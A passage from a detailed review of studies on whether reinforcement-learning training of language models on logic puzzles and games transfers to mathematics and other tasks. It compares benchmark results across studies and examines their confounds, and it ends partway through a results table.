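| 32B base | 4.5 | 68.6 | 45.0 |
| 32B after puzzles | 19.6 | 82.0 | 57.5 |
| 32B instruction-trained | 10.0 | 82.2 | 57.5 |

The gains over the base models are large, but a base model is a weak baseline because it may stray from the question or fail to give its answer in the required format. Puzzle training rewards clearly marked answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to present answers rather than to reason better.

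The instruction-trained versions are a harder comparison because they are already trained to answer questions. Against them, the smaller puzzle-trained model is 3.7 points ahead on AIME, 2.5 ahead on the AMC and 4.6 behind on MATH500. The AIME lead is doubtful, because it relies on a score of 6.3 percent for the instruction-trained model on AIME 2024, while He and colleagues measured 9.8 percent for the same model. That would cut the puzzle-trained model's lead to 0.2 points. The larger puzzle-trained model does better against its instruction-trained counterpart. It ties on the AMC, is 0.2 points behind on MATH500, and is 9.6 points ahead on AIME, or about three questions in 30. But Alibaba's training differed from the puzzle training in almost every respect, so comparing the finished models is not a controlled test of puzzles.

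### Puzzles as an addition to mathematics

*SynLogic* also tested adding puzzles to mathematics training. One copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, and another trained on the same problems plus about 17,000 puzzles, with identical settings. After the same number of steps, the two copies had about the same average score on three mathematics tests, although the copy trained on both had seen fewer mathematics problems. That copy also scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning from unfamiliar rules.

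The researchers conclude that puzzles make mathematics training more efficient. The mixed copy was indeed ahead after equal numbers of mathematics problems, but by then it had trained more in total because it had also done puzzles. Comparing the copies after equal numbers of training steps is fairer. That comparison suggests that puzzles could replace a good share of the mathematics problems without making the model worse at mathematics, which is useful to a developer who is short of mathematics problems. But it isn't evidence that puzzles improve a model's mathematics more than mathematics problems do. A parallel experiment with programming problems had similar results.

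The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a mix of mathematics and programming, and compared it with one trained on the same mix plus 17,000 puzzles, again for the same number of steps. Adding the puzzles raised the AIME 2024 score from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, a gain equivalent to less than half a question. The score on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, rose from 55.2 to 57.5 percent. The clear gains were on logic tests, including 10 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which tests difficult reasoning.

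*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) included mathematics in both stages of training. The instruction-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters first learned to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, half of them to puzzles and half to mathematics problems. It then had 370 steps of reinforcement learning on another half-and-half mix, with AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 as the mathematics. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.6 percent to 62.0 after imitation, then fell to 60.6 after reinforcement learning. Its score on the paper's own puzzle test rose from 46.6 to 62.6 during reinforcement learning.

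The rise in mathematics came with the imitation training, which included many worked mathematics solutions, and the design does not separate out the contribution of the puzzles. Chen, He and colleagues write that they saw no transfer from puzzles to general reasoning in this model. The figures support the claim that the model kept its mathematics while it learned puzzles, but not the abstract's claim of generalisation to mathematics. Even keeping its mathematics depended on the training recipe, since variants with a different order of training or a different balance of easy and hard puzzles finished between 48.0 and 58.8 percent on AIME.

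Faulty puzzles may have made the reinforcement learning less effective. In one comparison, mixed training failed to teach Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps on a grid, unless the model had first imitated solutions to it. Chen, He and colleagues attributed this to the puzzle's complexity. Xu and colleagues later found that the verifiers for some puzzles, including Light Up, rejected valid solutions, which could cause the same failure. They also removed the crosswords because they contained made-up filler letters.

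*Enigmata* also describes a cleaner experiment on a much larger model, with 200 billion parameters, of which about 20 billion are active at any moment. ByteDance had already used this base model to build Seed1.5-Thinking, a strong reasoning model. Chen, He and colleagues repeated its reinforcement learning with the same data plus 20,000 puzzles, for a comparable number of steps:

| Test | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
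|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| BeyondAIME | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3 | 78.1 |

The paper calls this almost a free lunch. All four scores rose, which would happen about one time in 16 if the puzzles made no difference and the tests were independent. But the largest gain is little more than half an AIME question, and with only one run of each kind, we can't tell whether a repeat would give the same result.

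*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit from adding puzzles. The researchers had language-model agents write new puzzle types, starting from 400 existing ones and ending with 953. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on AIME problems, on the puzzles, or on both, so both designs can be compared on one model. The figures below are averages over five mathematics tests after 240 training steps.

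| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.1 |
| Puzzles alone | 28.4 |
| AIME problems alone | 32.6 |
| AIME problems and puzzles | 38.0 |

Training on puzzles alone raised the score by 11.3 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on real competition problems. Some of both gains presumably came from learning how to answer questions at all. That can't explain the further 5.4 points from adding puzzles to the AIME problems, because the model trained on AIME problems alone had also learned to answer questions.

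The intermediate scores suggest that the puzzles may have helped because they gave the model something it could still learn from after it had stopped improving on AIME problems alone. With only AIME problems, the average was 32.2 after 160 steps, 32.7 after 200 and 32.6 after 240. With puzzles added, it rose from 35.2 to 36.4 to 38.0 over the same steps. The gain could also come from something specific to puzzles. Adding new mathematics problems instead of puzzles would help distinguish these explanations, but the study has no such run.

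Adding more training data doesn't always help. With ARC-AGI tasks in the mix along with the puzzles, the mathematics average fell to 28.9, well below the score from training on AIME problems alone.

### Puzzles against fresh mathematics problems

Zeng and colleagues came closest to running the missing comparison. They started with OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on all 400 of their puzzle types, with no separate mathematics set, and another on DeepMath-103K, the large set of mathematics problems, using the same settings and number of steps. The puzzle-trained copy scored about 2 points higher on average across six tests.

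Two of those six tests cover programming and logic, where a model trained only on mathematics is at an obvious disadvantage. The results were closer on the mathematics tests. The puzzle-trained copy did better on OlympiadBench and on OMEGA, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, and about equally well on AIME. Still, tying on AIME with a model trained on a dataset built for mathematics is a strong result for puzzles, and none of the other studies has a control this demanding.

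Some of the 400 types are mathematics, such as finding an antiderivative or the lowest point of a polynomial, so the result is not entirely about puzzles in the everyday sense. OMEGA includes some logic puzzles, so part of that test resembles the training. The tie on AIME and the lead on OlympiadBench are better evidence of transfer.

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training it for 1,100 more hours on the puzzles raised its average on the same six tests by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points from 3,600 more hours on the original problems. This shows that new material can help a model that has stopped improving, which fits the pattern in the study by Liu, Wu and colleagues. The new material may not have had to be puzzles,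 since the comparison was with problems that the model had already learned most of what it could from.

### Variety or number of examples

Zeng and colleagues' experiment with 1 to 256 puzzle types suggests that the variety of training puzzles matters as well as their quantity. However, they tested those models only on other puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps with mathematics.

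He and colleagues varied the number of types while keeping the total number of examples at about 16,000. Their measure was BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, on which the untrained model scored 65.9 percent:

| Puzzle types | Examples of each | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

They conclude that variety is crucial. The 400-type model did best, but 25 types beat 100, and with only one random selection of types at each size, chance could have affected the results a good deal. The test may also favour the larger collection, because He and colleagues drew some of the keywords for their generators from BBH problems, so a model trained on more types is more likely to have seen something close to a BBH task.

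He et al. report mathematics results only for training on the full suite. They trained the instruction-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters for 400 steps on 418 puzzle types. Its AIME 2024 score, averaged over 128 attempts per question, rose from 9.8 to 14.0 percent, and its GSM8K score rose from 82.3 to 91.4. The AIME gain is little more than one question. The GSM8K gain is far too large to be sampling error, but it could partly reflect how the model presents its answers. The researchers had found that a better prompt and more lenient answer matching raised the same model's BBH score from 62.7 to 70.4 without any puzzle training. They also compared short machine-written descriptions of their puzzles and of GSM8K problems, and found little similarity.

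Liu, Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether puzzle variety improves mathematics. They compared their 400 original types with the expanded collection of 953. After equal numbers of steps, training on the expanded collection gave a mathematics average 3.0 points higher. But that collection also contained almost four times as many problems, and the agents may have written better ones. When the researchers cut both sets to 236 problems each, the advantage shrank to 1.0 point. They also expanded 30 of Enigmata's types, and with the number of problems and steps matched, the advantage was about 1.5 points. New types seem to help a little, but these comparisons change the quality of the puzzles along with their variety.

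Results from self-play suggest the opposite. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play simple two-player games against themselves, rewarding them according to whether they won or lost. The games were noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on all three for 400 steps raised its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4 percent, about nine-tenths of that gain.

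It seems more likely that three-card poker drew out reasoning the model was already capable of than that it taught nine-tenths of what a model needs to improve at competition mathematics. If so, many other tasks would probably do the same. Variety in training might still matter for what a model learns beyond its existing abilities, which would fit the larger effects of variety on unfamiliar puzzles.

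Reinforcement learning helped only when the reward was meaningful. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve the model's benchmark scores, and training against a fixed opponent improved them less than self-play did. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. This raised the average score to 39.7, a gain about half as large as the one from self-play.

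They then used GPT-4.1 to label the model's reasoning, looking for habits that might have carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the mathematics solutions. The researchers treat the similar rates as near-perfect transfer, but a model could also have learned to work through cases from mathematical writing, where the habit is common.

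### The studies side by side

In rows marked "alone", the first score is from the model before puzzle training. In rows marked "added", it is from a model given the same kind of training without puzzles. The table leaves out Reasoning Gym because its generated tasks include ordinary algebra and arithmetic. Reasoning Gym's results are in the section "Which kinds of task help which others".

| Study | Starting model | Puzzles | Design | Mathematics or science result (%) | Comparison |
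|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, Gao and colleagues | Qwen 7B, instruction-trained | Knights and knaves | Alone | AIME up 125% and AMC up 38%, both relative | None |
| *LogicPuzzleRL* | Same model for every game | Seven games | Alone | Seven tests: 44.5 → 48.2 | Models trained on one game |
| *SynLogic* | Qwen 32B base | 35 types | Alone | AIME 2024: 4.5 → 19.6 | Instruction-trained version: 10.0 |
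| He and colleagues | Qwen 7B, instruction-trained | 418 types | Alone | AIME 2024: 9.8 → 14.0 | None on mathematics |
| Zeng and colleagues | ProRL 1.5B, reasoning model | 400 types, some mathematical | Alone | Six tests, four of them mathematics: up 3.4 points | More of the original training: up 0.5 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Qwen 4B base | Three games | Alone | Eight tests: 34.0 → 44.5 | Imitating expert games: 39.7 |
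| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Qwen 8B base | 953 types | Alone | Five tests: 17.1 → 28.4 | AIME problems alone: 32.6 |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Qwen 8B base | 953 types | Added | Five tests: 32.6 → 38.0 | Built in |
| *SynLogic* | Qwen 32B base | 35 types | Added | AIME 2024: 34.5 → 35.8; GPQA: 55.2 → 57.5 | Built in |
| Chen, He and colleagues | Base of Seed1.5-Thinking | Enigmata puzzles | Added | AIME 2025: 74.0 → 75.9; GPQA: 77.3 → 78.1 | Built in |
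| Chen, He and colleagues | Qwen 32B after imitation | 36 types and ARC-AGI | Mixed with mathematics | AIME 2024: 62.0 → 60.6 | No run without puzzles |

When models train only on puzzles, the starting model explains much of the difference between studies. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained five models on the same three games. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while a Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4. Liu, Wu and colleagues found the same contrast within one model family. Training on their puzzles raised the Qwen base model's score by 11.3 points, but raised the score of the finished reasoning version, which started at 68.1, by only 1.6.

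Lack of room for improvement can't be the whole reason, because the finished model still failed most questions from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and its score there rose only from 40.9 to 42.0 percent. It seems more likely that puzzle training teaches a base model much of what other training would, such as reasoning at length and stating a clear answer, so a model that already does these things gains less. The stalled model in Zeng and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, because it gained 3.4 points even though it had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, some of it on logic problems.

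## Which kinds of task help which others

Most of the studies described so far measure transfer only from puzzles to mathematics. If a model also gets better at mathematics after training on science questions or ordinary conversation, then a gain after puzzle training is weak evidence that puzzles in particular help. Several groups have checked this by training copies of one model on different kinds of task and testing each copy on the other kinds. They found that mathematics scores improve after almost any reinforcement learning, provided the starting model has had little of it before, while logic puzzle scores improve mainly after training on logic puzzles.

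### Gains across the categories of Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-trained model, on one category of their generated tasks at a time. On new tasks from the same category, scores rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic and 2.0 in cognition, which includes tracking a coloured cube through rotations. In another experiment, they tested copies on categories that were not in their training. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with a dash where the paper has no result.

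| Tested on | Score before (%) | Algebra training | Algorithmic training | Logic training | Games training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | own category | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5 | +7.2 | own category | +2.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | own category |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
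| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |

The experiments on algorithmic training and algebra training used different algebra tasks, and the untrained model scored 5 percent on the first set and 24 percent on the second. The gains in algebra therefore aren't comparable, even though algorithmic training appears to have helped more.

Eleven combinations are missing, including logic training tested on algebra, arithmetic or geometry. Those three would have been the most comparable to the studies that train on knights and knaves puzzles and test on mathematics. The paper also reports results on ARC tasks for two of the copies, and both did slightly worse than the untrained model.

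The large gains in algebra and geometry are hard to interpret. The algorithmic training included converting numbers between bases and solving cryptarithms, so it was partly arithmetic. Games training is further from algebra, but the model's reward on the games levelled off early, and a skill it barely learned is unlikely to have caused a 21.8-point gain in algebra. Geometry started at 0.8 percent, and at least some of its questions require answers in an exact form, such as coordinates rounded to three decimal places. A model that ignored those instructions would score close to zero however much geometry it knew. Learning to follow answer formats could therefore account for a good part of the gains in this table (see "Gains that the puzzles may not have caused").

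Stojanovski and colleagues also trained models on a mix of generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested them on two standard benchmarks. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, the Qwen model's score rose 9.7 points to 58.2 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model of the same size, gained 1.1 points. On GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 points. The standard error is about 0.7 points for each MATH score and 1.2 points for each GSM8K score, so only the Qwen model's gain on MATH is clearly more than noise.

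The model was trained and tested on mathematics, so even the 9.7-point gain is not transfer from unrelated puzzles. The gain may also overstate how much mathematics the model learned. The GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples and the MATH prompts none, so a model that did not format its answers reliably had more to gain on MATH from learning the format.

### Mathematics improves after almost any training

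In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of training and test task in a smaller grid. They trained four copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO on 5,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on multiple-choice science questions, one on knights and knaves, and one on puzzles from Enigmata's 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed between the first training step and the last.

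| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Knights and knaves | Enigmata puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Enigmata puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. *Logic-RL* made no such comparison, and this result suggests that much of the gain it reported could have come from reinforcement learning in general. The copies' scores already differed by up to 5 points at the first step, so their final scores are a better guide than their gains to which training worked best. Mathematics training had the highest final score at 66.3 percent, followed by science at 62.6, knights and knaves at 60.6 and the Enigmata puzzles at 58.4.

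Even these gains probably overstate how much mathematics the copies learned. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.6 percent for the same base model on the same 500 problems, higher than any of the four trained copies in the grid. The two groups presumably prompted the model or scored its answers differently. If so, the base model in the grid was losing many marks on problems it could already solve, and any training that fixed this would look like a gain in mathematics.

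Starting from that higher baseline, Yin and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 5,000 competition problems, with a rule-based check of each answer. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, a task that has very little to do with mathematics. A neural network trained on human preferences scored each chat reply without seeing a reference answer.

| Test | Base model (%) | After mathematics (%) | After chat (%) |
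|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| AIME, average of 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |

Chat training did about as well as mathematics training on everything except AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. On MATH500, the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent for the base model to 20.0 percent after chat training and 19.6 percent after mathematics training. Better formatting can't explain the improvement on MATH500, because only 1.8 percent of the base model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format.

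The training method mattered more than the subject. When the researchers trained copies to imitate 5,000 written examples instead of using reinforcement learning, the MATH500 score fell to 65.8 percent with mathematics solutions and to 46.2 percent with chat conversations. Yin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on chat may have rewarded good reasoning indirectly, since a network that predicts human preferences probably gives higher scores to correct answers. But if chat prompts can raise MATH500 by 7.6 points, a similar gain after puzzle training doesn't need an explanation specific to puzzles.

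### Logic puzzles mostly need their own training

Training on other tasks improves puzzle performance much less. In the grid by Yang and colleagues, the copy trained on knights and knaves reached 97.7 percent on those puzzles, while the other three scored between 26 and 33 percent. On the Enigmata puzzles, the copy trained on them reached 29.0 percent, and no other copy scored above 6.2 percent. Knights and knaves training raised the Enigmata score by only 3.4 points, slightly less than mathematics training did. If practice in deduction had taught the model logical reasoning in general, one would expect it to help more on other puzzles, given how much it helped on competition mathematics.

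The science results, measured on GPQA, fall in between. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The base model scored about 10 percent. The copies trained on mathematics and on knights and knaves finished at 19.6 and 21.5 percent, still below chance, so their gains probably came from giving more answers in a form the test accepts. Only the copies trained on science and on the Enigmata puzzles finished above 25 percent.

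In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide across six domains. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, programming, science, logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what code does without running it). They trained Qwen base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then on all 18,000 together. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they had trained on them, although the larger model made modest gains on tables. For each domain, training on the full mixture worked about as well as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

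The difficulty of the problems mattered as well as their subject. Training on other domains readily improved scores on MATH500 and the AMC but helped much less on AIME, and programming showed the same contrast between easy and hard tests. Harder training problems didn't improve results on every test. When Cheng and colleagues compared hard mathematics problems with an unfiltered set, the hard ones gave a higher AIME score (21.7 percent against 15.8) but a lower HumanEval score (73.1 against 82.3).

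Models trained on the whole of Guru, which includes zebra puzzles, scored 39 percent on large zebra puzzles at the smaller model size and 45 percent at the larger. Models that other groups had trained from the same base models, mainly on mathematics, scored between 0.5 and 1.2 percent. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning. The scoring gives partial credit, and even a random arrangement would get a few entries right, so scores near 1 percent suggest that the mathematics models often failed to return a complete grid.

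The pass@k results are better evidence that puzzle training teaches something new. On zebra puzzles, the Guru models stayed ahead of their base models even when both had many attempts. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up at 64 attempts, the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported. The larger base model never caught up there, so the contrast between puzzles and mathematics is less clear at that size.

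### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also trained models on one kind of task after another. They tested these models separately from those in the grid, and the two sets of scores are at different levels, so the comparisons below are only between models in the same test.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 82.8 | – |
| Science only | – | 38.3 |
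| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training the model on mathematics and then science harmed its performance in neither subject. In the reverse order, the model lost much of what it had learned about science and ended up worse at mathematics than if it had skipped the science training.

Adding knights and knaves produced even larger differences between training orders. Training on knights and knaves, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 70.0 percent over the three tests, while the reverse order gave 56.3 percent. Although the reverse order ended with knights and knaves, the model scored only 63.8 percent on them, compared with 88.1 percent when it trained on them alone. Mixing all three kinds from the start gave the best average, 71.9 percent, and raised the knights and knaves score to 95.4 percent.

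Training on Enigmata puzzles in a separate stage seems to have hurt mathematics slightly. The model scored 79.7 percent on mathematics when the puzzle stage came before mathematics training and 78.8 percent when it came after, compared with 82.8 percent without puzzles. A stage of knights and knaves puzzles made almost no difference in either order. The study reports no repeat runs, and chance could explain a gap of 3 or 4 points on 500 problems. Still, results from mixing puzzles with mathematics may not hold when a model trains on them in separate stages.

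### What mathematics training does for other tasks

Two further studies ask how far mathematics training carries over to other work. Neither trains on logic puzzles, and at first sight they disagree.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) began *Breaking Barriers* with an observational study of 18 published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. They compared each with its starting model on 16 benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy fields such as law and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the rest. A few extreme cases affect these averages, including one model that gained 30 points on its own kind of task and lost 23 elsewhere. The median changes were smaller, a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 2.5, and 13 of the 18 models did better on their own kinds of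 task than on the others.

Published models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled study. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 knowledge questions, using GRPO and identical settings for all three. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.13 points and lowered other scores by an average of 1.81 points.

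They conclude that gains carry over between mathematics and programming, which both need strict step-by-step reasoning, but not from these to looser fields like law. The individual scores support the first claim, since six of the seven programming scores improved after mathematics training. The second claim depends heavily on one test of financial questions, FinBench, where the score fell from 52.0 to 44.7 percent. Scores on the other four knowledge tests changed by less than 3 points, and two of them rose. The copy trained on knowledge questions scored even lower on FinBench, at 41.4 percent, so a mismatch between mathematics and finance can't be the main reason for the fall.

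The result also changed with the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics scores rose by 6.47 points and scores on the other tests rose by 1.41. They stress that the gap between these two changes was about 5 points for both models, but Llama still improved on the other tests. Its results on individual tests varied widely. One medical test rose from 20 to 54 percent, far more than could come from learning medicine through mathematics problems, while a basic programming test fell from 56 to 40 percent.

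Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems and another to imitate a larger model's reasoning on the same problems.

| Test | Base model (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation (%) |
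|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two copies score similarly on mathematics but very differently on other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved or preserved every other ability in the table, while imitation badly damaged two of them. An imitation stage at the start of a puzzle study can therefore lower scores outside its subject as well as raise scores within it.

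Huan and colleagues also checked more than 20 published models, using a measure they call the Transferability Index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

Models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher index values than models trained by imitation, but the raw scores are easier to trust. The index exaggerates gains from a low starting point. In the controlled experiment, the ACPBench score rose sixfold and supplied about 87 percent of the reinforcement-learning copy's total relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The index also becomes very large when mathematics barely improves, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. Mostly for that reason, a third copy, which imitated shorter answers from the larger model, got the highest value of the three for other reasoning, 741.5.

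The two studies probably disagree mostly because they started from different models. Huan and colleagues used a base model, while Hu and colleagues ran their main experiment on a model that had already learned to reason. As in the puzzle studies, the base model had more room to improve. The two models also differ about ninefold in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier training.

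### Is it a matter of what the model read in pretraining?

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both attribute the uneven pattern to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Qwen's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so the models already have abilities in those fields that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out. The data included few logic puzzles, so the models have to learn those by practice. This explanation applies the elicitation argument to each field separately. If it is right, fields that are common in the pretraining data should improve with any training, while rare ones should improve only with training in that field.

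| Trained on | Tested on | Change (points) | Study | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | MATH500 | +7.6 | Yin and colleagues | Yes |
| Knights and knaves | MATH500 | +24.2 | Yang and colleagues | Yes |
| Mathematics | Enigmata puzzles | +3.8 | Yang and colleagues | Yes |
| Logic | Games | −0.8 | Stojanovski and colleagues | Yes |
| Logic | Cognition | +13.3 | Stojanovski and colleagues | No |
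| Mathematics | Planning | +54.7 | Huan and colleagues | No |
| Knowledge questions | Finance | −10.6 | Hu and colleagues | No |
| Other domains | AIME | little gain | Cheng and colleagues | No |

Models improved on cognition puzzles and formal planning problems without training on them, even though both are presumably rare in ordinary text. One possible defence of the explanation is that the models only learned to present their answers properly. This is plausible for planning, where imitation raised the score as much as reinforcement learning did. But it could also account for the mathematics gains in the grid by Yang and colleagues, which started from an unusually low baseline. Those gains are some of the best evidence for the explanation, so discounting the planning result for this reason would mean discounting them too.

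The finance result is a different kind of failure, because text about finance, law and medicine is plentiful, and by this account tests in those fields should gain from almost any training. Perhaps they don't because their answers depend heavily on facts, and practice on other questions doesn't supply the facts a model is missing. If so, to gain from such practice, a model would need to have read a lot about the field and also to have an ability in it that it often fails to use.

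The AIME results suggest difficulty as a rival explanation. AIME tests mathematics, which Qwen models supposedly know best, but it gains much less from training on other domains than easier mathematics does. The tests that Cheng and colleagues found hardest to improve by training on other domains also had the lowest starting scores, and several came from the supposedly rare domains. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a task's difficulty from that of the model having seldom seen it. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. The base model in the grid began at about 21 percent on knights and knaves, so it had some ability to build on, yet mathematics training added only 9 points.

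Training on puzzles seems to help little with other puzzles, perhaps partly because the training is narrow. The logic training in the grid used a single puzzle type. Training on Enigmata's 36 types, by contrast, raised knights and knaves scores by 12.8 points, more than mathematics or science did. This result and Zeng and colleagues' results on held-out puzzle types suggest that rare tasks can gain from one another when the training is varied enough.

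Comparisons between model families give mixed evidence for the pretraining explanation. Training on the same generated mathematics raised the MATH score by 9.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, which fits the explanation if Qwen's pretraining text contained more mathematics. But the Llama model that Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics gained more in mathematics than their Qwen-based model, which had already learned to reason by imitation. Neither group that proposed the explanation counted how often each kind of task appears in the pretraining text, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated its influence from other causes. A direct test would need models pretrained on known amounts of each kind of task.

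## What a model carries over from puzzles to mathematics

Few developers publish their models' training data, so it is hard to tell whether puzzles taught a model something new or brought back something it had learned earlier. The Allen Institute for AI did release the data for its OLMo 3 models. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model further on four kinds of puzzle and tested its mathematics after each stage. This further training, unlike that of *Enigmata*, contained no mathematics, so any gain has to come from the puzzles or from what the model already knew.

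### Four puzzles, imitation and reinforcement learning

The puzzles come from Simon Tatham's collection of small logic games, which Estermann and colleagues had also used. In Bridges, the solver joins islands so that each has the number of bridges written on it. Pattern is a nonogram. In Undead, the solver places monsters in a grid of mirrors so that the number visible from each edge position matches the number given there. In Galaxies, the solver divides the grid into regions that are each symmetric about a dot.

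The starting model, OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, had learned to follow instructions by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore first used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. After that, the model solved 22 to 45 percent of the puzzles, depending on the type.

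They then trained two copies by reinforcement learning with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that limits each update based on the whole attempt rather than token by token. Attempts could run to 28,000 tokens, and GRPO had been unstable at such lengths in pilot runs. The reward was mainly for a fully correct grid, with partial credit equal to the cube of the share of correct cells. Without a weighting for the cells the solver has to fill, a half-correct grid would earn 0.125 and a 90 percent correct grid would earn 0.73.

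The second copy had the same puzzles, settings and number of steps, plus a bonus for correct solutions that were unusual. To measure how unusual a solution is, a frozen copy of the model from the end of the imitation stage reads it and assigns each token a probability. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an expected token scores near zero and an unexpected one scores high. The novelty of a solution, s, is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens, and

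bonus = 0.1 × (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct attempts at the same puzzle. The fraction is limited to between −2 and 2, so the bonus lies between −0.2 and +0.2. A correct solution loses a little reward if its approach is common and gains a little if its approach is rare. A wrong attempt gets no bonus, however original.

Averaging surprise over all the tokens would not work, because most of a 25,000-token solution is predictable whichever approach it takes. Across solutions to one problem, the average over all tokens had a standard deviation of only 0.024, compared with about 0.28 for the average over the top 100 tokens. The reference copy is frozen so that the definition of "unusual" doesn't shift as the model changes.

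### Most of the single-attempt gain came before reinforcement learning

OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-level problems in an easy and a hard version. The hard version has 100 problems. The researchers sampled 32 attempts per problem. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 in percent.

| Stage | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@32 | OlymMATH-Easy pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
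| Starting model | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| After imitation | 27.0 | 73.1 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 23.0 |
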